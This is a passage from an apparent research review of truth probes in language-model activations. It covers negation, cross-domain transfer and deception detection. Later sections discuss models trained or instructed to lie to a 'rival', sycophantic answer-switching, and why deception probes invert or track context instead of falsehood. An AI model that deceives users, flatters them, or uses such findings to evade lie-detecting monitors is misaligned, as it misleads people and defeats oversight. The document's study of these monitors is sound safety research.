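|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Facts, negated, with other negations in training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Companies, negated, with other negations in training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found some other property that matches truth in the training data. They suggest "true and contains no negation" as one possibility.

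That suggestion doesn't quite fit the reported accuracies. A probe that worked that way would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time, not 37%. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the plain one, which is about 18% of the time for the facts. The real probes' accuracy fell between these two figures, so they often treated a negated statement as if the "not" were missing.

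The second test is weaker evidence. The training data for the facts contained 550 negated statements and about 16,000 plain ones, so a probe could fit the data well while getting most of the negations wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negations would probably produce better probes. Their deeper objection is that researchers can label only clear-cut statements, and on those, truth will always coincide with other properties, such as being verifiable or commonly believed.

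They also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, on pairs made of a statement and its negation. The probes satisfied the consistency formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probes gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so they had mostly learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average activation was supposed to prevent this. The subtraction may have failed because these probes had a hidden layer. A linear probe would give both groups the same average score before converting scores to probabilities.

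### What the failure says about belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even an accurate probe would not settle whether language models have beliefs. Suppose an investor has an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, but those forecasts are not what the uncle believes. They cite a proposal by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that an activation pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, is used by the model, and can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only whether the pattern carries the information.

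However, Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They disagree with critics who argue that a system trained only to predict the next word can't be tracking truth. Much like Azaria and Mitchell, they reply that tracking truth may help with prediction, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. They consider whether models have beliefs a largely empirical question.

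### A second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions instead of one. They took statements on six topics, negated each with "not", and recorded the activations at the full stop in layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. They model each activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is the polarity, +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also runs from false to true when a statement is affirmative, but it runs the other way when the statement contains "not".

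| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

t_P is positive for the two statements about France and negative for the two about Japan. So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not". It could also be tracking something simpler, such as whether the model associates Paris with the country named.

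For a single topic, the formula always fits the average activations, because any two vectors can be written as a sum and a difference of two others. The vector t_G + t_P is half the difference between the averages of true and false affirmative statements, and t_G − t_P is half the same difference for negated statements. The formula is informative because the same two directions work for several topics. When Bürger and colleagues fitted them on five topics and tested them on the sixth, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P did well on affirmative statements but had nearly 0% accuracy on negated ones.

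### Why a probe inverts

The formula predicts what will happen to a difference-of-means probe fitted only on affirmative statements. Its direction is

(μ + t_G + t_P) − (μ − t_G − t_P) = 2(t_G + t_P)

The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking of statements, so the probe's weights can be taken as t_G + t_P. A negated statement lies at τ(t_G − t_P) from the average of its set, so its score relative to that average is

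(t_G + t_P) · τ(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

where |t_G| and |t_P| are the lengths of the two vectors. The terms containing t_G·t_P cancel, so this holds whatever the angle between the directions.

As an example, let t_G be (1, 0) and let t_P point along the second axis with three different lengths:

| t_P | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, true | Negated, false | On negated statements, the probe |
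|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 | Inverts |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | Guesses |
| (0, 0.5) | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | Transfers |

The probe separates affirmative statements perfectly in all three cases, so testing it on them cannot show which case applies. Scores here are relative to the average of each set, affirmative or negated. In practice, the two sets have different averages, so using one fixed threshold for both can cause further errors even when the direction transfers.

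### Negation from layer to layer

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* provides a check on this derivation because it covers every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe fitted on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on new plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false negation above the true ones. The probe began to transfer well to negated statements in the middle layers.

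The relative strength of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variation between the average activations of true and false statements, and t_G about 0.10. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was declining. If the two directions are roughly at right angles, each one's share is proportional to its squared length, so t_P would be about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, as in the first row of the table above.

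The formula correctly predicts the order of events, but the match isn't exact because these probes used logistic regression, which can find a different direction from the difference of means.

The early layers seem to represent the truth or familiarity of a claim with any "not" left out. The researchers describe the early probes as mainly capturing "sentence polarity", but this seems wrong, because a direction that detected only the word "not" could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones.

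Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in plots of Llama-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in later layers they pointed the same way. These are the three cases in the derivation, where t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P are perpendicular exactly when t_G and t_P have the same length.

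Model size seems to have a similar effect, since the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were opposed in the 13-billion-parameter model but aligned in the 70-billion one. Marks and Tegmark extend their explanation for model size to layers, proposing that earlier layers represent close association and later ones a more abstract property. But "smaller than" doesn't always behave like a negation. In Llama-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons of both kinds separated along t_G but not along t_P.

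### How the "not" takes effect

Work on how models process negation also points to the middle layers. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", mainly in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. In the middle layers, attention then passes on a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas", for example, promotes "solid". The same layers also suppress the negated concept, but less strongly.

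These models still answered negated prompts badly. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right answer on 95.2% of the plain prompts but on only 50.5% of the negated ones, although adding "not" shifted its preference towards the right answer in 97.4% of cases. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to as much as 67.8%, which suggests that those layers were restoring the familiar answer. The models completed sentences rather than judging them, so the link to t_G and t_P is only circumstantial.

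For their original objection, Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA-30B, which has 60 layers. Their result is puzzling because, if LLaMA-30B resembles Llama-3.1-8B, it should have resolved negation well before those layers. Late attention that favours the un-negated answer might help explain the result. Other possible reasons are that the model was older, that their statements were messier, and that they mainly used the last word's activation instead of the full stop's, although they saw little difference between the two in early tests.

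### Whether truth is two-dimensional

Bürger and colleagues conclude that several models represent truth in a two-dimensional subspace of activation space. Their main evidence comes from principal components of the average activations of true and false statements. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With negated statements added, two components together explained more than 60%, and their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a prominent third component.

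The layer-by-layer results suggest that this finding reflects layer 12, where the two directions happen to be about equally strong, more than it reflects truth itself. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* calls the plane a transitional stage in the model's processing, which seems right. Bürger and colleagues picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart within each set, and this may have hidden the transition. Because t_P separates the statements within a set just as well as t_G does, a layer can meet this criterion before the model has finished processing the negation.

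The two dimensions also don't capture everything a probe can use. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true and false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth within a single topic. Roughly, one direction in the plane tracks truth and the other tracks the truth of the claim before negation, and the balance between them depends on the layer.

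### Differences between models

If the balance also depends on the model, some models may have no direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) fitted four kinds of probe on affirmative statements from Bürger and colleagues' six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and five in Llama-3.1-70B. They transferred on all six only in the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions.

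Bao and colleagues infer that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes. In support, they note that the choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. They also checked that probes can't create a truth direction by themselves. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes' AUROC for new statements about animals was 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

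The trend with capability is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe that barely beat guessing passed. They also tested only one layer of each model, chosen by much the same criterion as Bürger and colleagues. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong and the derivation predicts scores near 0.5, so success on four topics out of six is unsurprising. Llama-2-7B may resolve negation later than the layer they tested, as Llama-2-13B does in Marks and Tegmark's plots.

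### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues also fitted probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic. The scores were higher for "and" than for "or" on three topics. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

Evaluating a probe separately on statements joined by "and" and statements joined by "or" is a weaker test than negation, because the probe can pass without any representation of either word. Its direction could simply count how many of the two claims are true. True "and" statements have two true claims and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one and false ones have none. The count therefore ranks every true statement above every false one within each set. A pair with one true claim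 and one false one is more informative, because it is false with "and" but true with "or". A probe with a single threshold can classify both versions correctly only if its score depends on which word joined the claims.

Bürger and colleagues used the same threshold for "and" and "or" statements. Their classifier, fitted on affirmative and negated statements, averaged 75% accuracy across the two kinds, against 70% for logistic regression. A classifier that counted true claims without error and required two would do about as well. It would label every "and" statement correctly and about half of the "or" statements, because nearly all of the true "or" statements in their data contained just one true claim. The real classifier may work differently, but its accuracy is not evidence that t_G reflects how the claims are joined.

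### Fitting on both polarities

Fitting probes on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes t_P cancel out, which remedies the failure on negations. Bürger and colleagues' classifier uses t_G for truth and a separate polarity direction to adjust the threshold. Its accuracy averaged 94% on new topics, including negated statements. Logistic regression fitted on the same data did equally well, so balanced data seem to matter more than the method. Contrast-consistent search reached 82%, using pairs like those on which Levinstein and Herrmann's version had failed.

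Treating polarity separately may matter more on less familiar text. Bürger and colleagues had Llama-3-8B play roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, then sorted its replies by hand. On 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, their classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%. Nearly all the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, so a classifier could have detected the scenario rather than the lie. Their classifier did label most of the honest replies in such scenarios as true, but there were only six such replies.

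*Social Priors* also used this approach to find its truth direction, which worked in 15 models, as the previous section described. The researchers fitted the direction to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish words, together with their negations. They then trained copies of the model on invented documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants, such as to help others or to exploit them. When they measured each copy's activations along the unchanged direction, the account it had been trained on scored as more true than the rival accounts. The result also held when the researchers negated the claims. This check matters because a direction like t_P could give a high score to any claim whose words the documents had repeatedly linked.

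## Transfer across kinds of truth, harder tasks and changed contexts

Fitting a probe on both affirmative and negated statements produces a truth direction that still works when a sentence contains "not". Researchers disagree about whether such a direction also works for sums, stories, moral judgements or lies.

### Many datasets and pairs of tasks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, collected 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. Each example contained a right or wrong answer, which Llama-2-7B-chat read but did not write. The researchers fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks, then tested them on eight datasets from the other three: closed-book questions, summaries and sentence completion. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream, which raised accuracy by at least three percentage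 points. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Fitted on | Tested on | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Other TruthfulQA questions | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | The eight datasets | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The eight datasets | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including the eight | New examples from the eight | 79% | 72% |

A probe fitted only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did little better than guessing on other tasks. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers added training tasks. Adding examples from each dataset helped far less, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. Asking the model directly whether an answer was correct gave 65% accuracy.

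These results suggest that the tasks share part of a truth direction, but 70% is far from reliable. Each dataset also seems to have useful features of its own. On XSum, a set of news summaries, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when the training data included XSum examples.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". They fitted probes to detect errors in models' own answers on ten datasets. The probes transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks, they did no better than measures based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

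*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on seven question sets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions, but not to or from the biology and arithmetic sets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. A probe fitted on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines between the correctness directions for ARC, MMLU-Biology and TruthfulQA. In five models, none was above 0.31 and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

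Azizian and colleagues call a cosine below 0.5 near-orthogonal, which is a loose threshold, since 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 means considerable overlap.

They also fitted probes that could use only a few entries of each activation, and found that probes for different tasks mostly used different entries. This is weak evidence for separate directions. If many entries contain the same information, the probe needs only a few of them, and small quirks of the data may determine which ones it uses.

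Part of the conflict probably arises because Liu and colleagues used answers from datasets and other models, while the other two groups used answers that the model had written itself. A model often gets a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, so a probe for its errors can succeed by detecting difficult questions. In Orgad and colleagues' data, probes on Mistral-7B-instruct had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, and 0.85 to 0.92 on the answer itself. Trivia questions and sums are difficult for largely different reasons, so it's not surprising that the directions differ.

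### What failed transfer leaves open

Two kinds of statement may share a truth direction even if a probe fitted on one fails on the other. In one of the previous section's examples, the truth direction was (1, 1) for affirmative statements and (1, −1) for negated ones. A probe fitted on the affirmative statements did no better than chance on the negated ones, although (1, 0) separates true from false in both. The affirmative statements gave the probe no reason to prefer (1, 0), because both entries predict their truth equally well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason against treating failed transfer as evidence that no general direction exists.

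The example also shows that a probe can work on both kinds of statement even if the model computes each kind of truth separately. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, and (1, 0) is half their sum. More generally, if truth moves activations along a different direction for each kind of statement, and these directions are all at right angles, their sum will separate true from false in every kind, apart from noise. A better test is whether the direction also works on a kind of statement not used to find it.

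Azizian and colleagues found that one probe fitted on all seven question sets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. Adding the seven separate probes together worked about as well. They take this as evidence that the probes are at right angles, but adding probes that pointed the same way wouldn't hurt performance either.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer on five kinds of truth, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

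- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: a description of an action, followed by "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong"

A probe fitted on any one of these kinds of truth transferred well to the others. For example, a probe fitted on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The probes also transferred to some earlier tests of deception, in which models concealed insider trading, deliberately underperformed or lied while playing a role.

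The wording of the claims may explain part of this success. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the claims and made false versions of them, sometimes by adding "not", so that word is a clue to the label in the first four sets. It is probably less useful in the ethical set, where "This is not wrong" can be true or false.

The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two new sets of lies. The first set tested sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. For comparison, they kept the question and expert the same but had the expert agree with the model's original answer.

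One difficulty with this test is that a model might change its answer because it treats the expert's opinion as evidence. The new answer then isn't a lie, and a truth probe should give it a high score. The model changed its answer more often when it had been less confident or wrong, which fits this explanation. The results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but that doesn't rule the explanation out, because the expert's opinion could still have misled the model on those questions.

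The second set began with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". It then presented true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data as the model's replies. The researchers counted the true statements as lies, because the user had asked for false ones. A probe that detected factual truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0 on this set, and one that detected compliance would have one near 1. The probes fitted on plain statements had an AUROC of about 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither reliably.

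A probe fitted on all the sets together worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that the single-domain probes failed to find them. But this probe has to score true statements above false ones in the plain sets and below them in the "dishonest person" set, so it can't track factual truth as Marks and Tegmark define it. It may track something closer to whether a reply is what the user asked for, or, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge, it may add together several narrower directions.

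### A cosine that takes account of the data

Probes can transfer almost perfectly between domains even when they are nearly at right angles to each other. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between probes was close to 0 for most pairs of domains, including definitional and empirical truth. They explain that activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions, so weights in the other dimensions hardly affect a probe's scores but do affect the angle between two probes.

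They therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix of the test data, Σ:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes. Suppose that these are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and that the entries of the activations vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. The two versions of the cosine are:

- Ordinary: (1 × 1 − 3 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = −0.8
- Weighted: (100 × 1 − 0.01 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 0.01 × 9) = 99.91 / 100.09 ≈ 0.998

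The probes behave almost identically, although the ordinary cosine between them makes them look almost opposed. For a typical activation such as (10, 0.1), their scores are 10.3 and 9.7, and for (−10, 0.1) they are −9.7 and −10.3.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine's R² was always at least 0.95.

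The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If one probe separates true from false almost perfectly on its own domain, another probe will do well there to the extent that their scores agree. The R² of 0.98 confirms this relationship but doesn't explain why the scores agree for some domains and not others.

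It does weaken the argument from right angles, because low ordinary cosines, like those in Azizian and colleagues' study, are compatible with good transfer. The researchers also measured failures of transfer directly, so those still need an explanation.

### Erasing shared directions

Ying and colleagues looked for directions that differed in how generally they applied. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five orthogonal directions, all of which worked across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading.

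They then removed these directions, along with others that only some domains shared, and fitted probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate on their own domain but close to chance on the rest. This is good evidence that the label can be read from many directions, some specific to one domain. It is weaker evidence that those narrow directions represent kinds of truth, because they could instead reflect quirks in how each dataset was written.

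A second procedure used LEACE, a concept-erasure method that changes activations as little as possible. The researchers erased one kind of truth, such as definitional truth, and fitted new probes on the altered activations. AUROC on the erased kind fell to about 0.5. Probes for the other kinds remained almost perfect on the kind they were trained on, but failed to transfer to some of the remaining kinds.

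If all five kinds of truth had depended on only one shared direction, erasing one kind would have erased them all. But LEACE needs to remove only one dimension to hide a yes-or-no property, so a second kind could remain readable even if it differed only slightly from the first. The selective failures of transfer are more informative, because they suggest that some kinds share directions that others lack.

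Ying and colleagues also fitted a model of this overlap, and it assigned most of the capacity to directions shared by three to six domains. They describe the result as mathematical validation of their hypothesis, which is too strong because the model already assumes that each probe's performance is a sum of contributions from shared subspaces.

### Base and chat models

Sycophantic answers were closer to other falsehoods in base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, than in chat models. Ying and colleagues fitted probes on the four non-ethical kinds of truth and tested them on sycophancy. AUROC fell from 0.74 in the base version to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

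They suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence is only correlational, and in the Qwen models the shift appeared only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights. It could also be a side effect of training that changes how models respond to users' opinions in general.

### Harder statements

Transfer also breaks down within a single subject as statements become harder to check. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used nine tasks, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 25, the share of all variation in activations that lay along each task's own truth direction fell sharply once a task required counting or arithmetic:

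| Task | Example | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France" | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia" | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | 1.1% |
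| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A direction can be useful even when truth accounts for a small share of the variation. At the same layer, truth accounted for only 1% of the variation in sums with one operation, but a probe fitted on those sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the first three factual tasks. A probe fitted on sums with two operations transferred much less well to those tasks, and its AUROC on sums with three operations was below 0.65.

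Counting became difficult at three cities. With only two, the model can check each city separately, as it does for a pair of facts. A probe fitted on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe fitted on lists of five reached 0.82. Because the model's activations contain some information about the answer, the researchers conclude that an inability to do the task can't explain the first probe's failure.

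That seems right, but 0.82 is well short of perfect, and the researchers did not check how accurately the models could answer these questions. An 8-billion-parameter model may not have determined by the last token whether a three-step calculation is correct. The harder statements were also longer. The results are therefore clearer evidence of a limit on reading truth from the last token of these small models (2 to 9 billion parameters) than of a limit on truth directions in general.

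### Asking the model to judge

Most of the experiments so far presented a statement with no instructions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with the question were almost at right angles to those found without it. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions.

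The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. With it, a probe fitted on two-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, and one fitted on single operations reached 1.0. But the question didn't help probes transfer to the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

In control experiments, when the researchers kept the question but left out "Answer:", the truth directions were close to those for plain statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with "Read the following sentence", the directions changed less, and transfer was about the same as without instructions. So the effect seems to require both a question and a place to answer it. A natural explanation is that the model represents its upcoming yes-or-no answer at that point, and does so in a similar way whatever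 the subject. The better transfer would then come partly from this representation of the answer, and not only from a shared representation of truth.

### Premises and instructions to deceive

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also reports a 2025 finding by Schouten and colleagues that adding a premise before a statement can change whether a probe classifies it as true. This isn't always a fault. If the premise sets a story in an alternative Europe, a probe for truth within the story should change its score, but a probe for real-world truth should not.

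A change of context can move a truth direction without destroying the information. *How Context Shapes Truth* describes the effect of context as a rotation and a change of scale, according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). A new probe can recover truth after such a change, even if the old one fails. By contrast, the altered wording in Haller and colleagues' study weakened even new probes.

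When a model is instructed to deceive, what it is supposed to say conflicts with the truth. Ying and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Long and colleagues in which probes tracked the instructed output instead of the truth.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), whose work Jayabahu discusses, used such instructions to train deception probes, contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. The probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on examples of strategic deception. However, the researchers had inserted true facts as the replies in the training data, so the data contained no actual lies. They acknowledge that their probe partly detects whether a scenario is related to deception.

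That may be enough to flag a suspicious conversation, but it isn't the same as detecting a false statement. Jayabahu fitted similar probes in a simple game and tested them on new wordings of the instruction to deceive. The probes did not consistently identify which answers were false, with an AUROC of 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for another. Jayabahu also cites Natarajan and colleagues' study of about 2,000 deception probes, in which the choice of contrasting prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC.

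### When truth and compliance coincide

Jayabahu used a game to study how a probe can appear to show that a model has hidden the truth. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. The model answers with a letter, and the code that links letters to values changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

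| Speaker | Secret value | Answer the task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

On ally trials, the secret value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these trials could be detecting either one, and testing it on more ally trials cannot show which. On rival trials the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

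Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the test. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret value on rival trials, but a probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore does not show that the model had learned to suppress the truth.

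Jayabahu points out that this is the same problem as fitting a probe only on affirmative statements, but with the speaker's role in place of polarity.

The probes did not invert in two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. Probes fitted on ally trials still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. This fits the idea that the inverted probes tracked the answer the model was about to give, since in these two models that answer no longer depended on the secret value. The experiment can't distinguish the answer the model was about to give from the answer the task required, because the fully deceptive models gave the required answer almost every time.

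In this comparison, the mixed probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled examples of deception, which a developer trying to catch a new kind of deception may not have. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have just found a copy of it. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that made the model work out the value by comparing two quantities. In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But this model deceived rivals only some of the time, and attempts to train a reliably deceptive one on this task failed.

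Jayabahu also tested whether training a model to deceive hides the truth more than instructing it to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe inverted completely on the trained model but worked well on the instructed one. But the instructed model also deceived less reliably. In eight pairs from other model families, where the trained and instructed models deceived equally reliably, the probe inverted completely on both.

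Fitting a new probe for each condition can also create misleading differences between conditions. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B on 14 variants of an instruction to deceive rivals. Probes fitted separately on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on its rival trials. A single probe fitted on a different reference instruction scored 0.875 to 1.000 on the rival trials of all 14 variants. For the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the variant's own probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe scored 0.986.

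A fixed probe tests whether the same direction still works on a new task, but it can miss a different direction that a newly trained probe would find. When Jayabahu moved probes from a task that stated the value to one where the model had to infer it, AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000.

The mixed probe could read the secret value perfectly, but adding its direction to the fully deceptive Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the push was 1.35 times the typical length of an activation. In the instructed version, the ally-fitted direction had a much larger effect than the mixed one. When the secret value was 1, pushes along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%, compared with 37% to 52% for the mixed direction. In a trained Qwen2.5-14B model, a larger push along the mixed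 direction raised the share to 57%. These pushes could have favoured one answer without changing any representation of the truth, so they don't establish whether the models use the secret value that the probe reads.

This ambiguity could contribute to the weak results on Ying and colleagues' "dishonest person" set, though Jayabahu doesn't claim that it explains other published failures. In Ying and colleagues' plain statements, the true reply is also the one the user expects, so a probe fitted on them can't distinguish truth from what the user expects.

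### Separating shared and context-specific directions

If training data mix a property with its context, one remedy is to label the contexts and fit the shared and specific parts separately. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose a method that does this. For an activation h from context z, it computes the score

w₀·h + w_z·h + b

The direction w₀ is the same in every context. Each context also has its own direction w_z, which must be at right angles to w₀. The method fits all these directions at the same time and can add a penalty if the shared direction works better in some contexts than in others. For text from an unknown context, a researcher can use w₀ alone.

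One test asked whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In the training data, 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases such as "The boy", and 95% of plural ones were in longer phrases with a relative clause. The researchers then changed this pattern in the test data. For layer 10 of GPT-2, accuracy was:

| Method | Same pattern | No pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
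| Difference of means | 93% | 50% | 6% |
| Logistic regression | 93% | 57% | 19% |
| Shared direction | 99% | 91% | 85% |

The difference-of-means probe had evidently learned to detect the type of phrase, a problem the shared direction mostly did not have. In a test on toxic language, shared directions were also the most accurate on average for demographic groups missing from the training data. Adding the context-specific part often made a direction more effective at changing the model's output, but less accurate as a probe when the pattern changed.

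Karlekar and colleagues did not test the method on truth, though it would suit the problem because kinds of statement, polarity and instructions could all serve as contexts. But it needs labelled examples from each context, and it did not always find a reliable shared direction. When the researchers used it to detect harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B and reversed the training pattern, the shared direction at layer 10 was 45% accurate, which was better than the other methods but worse than guessing.

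## Changing a model's judgement of truth along a direction

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use the truth directions that probes find. They asked models to label statements TRUE or FALSE, then tried to reverse the labels by shifting activations along those directions.

### From Chicago to Toronto

They first used activation patching to decide which activations to push. Their prompt contained two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the last statement true.

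The researchers ran Llama-2-13B on the Toronto prompt and saved every activation. They ran it repeatedly on the Chicago prompt, each time replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the Toronto run and letting the later layers compute as usual. After each run, they recorded the log probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. The more a replacement raised this difference, the more that activation mattered to the answer.

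Three groups of activations mattered:

- Activations at the city's name probably represent which city it is.
- Activations at the last word of the statement and its full stop come after the whole claim but before the answer. Marks and Tegmark suggest that they represent whether the statement is true.
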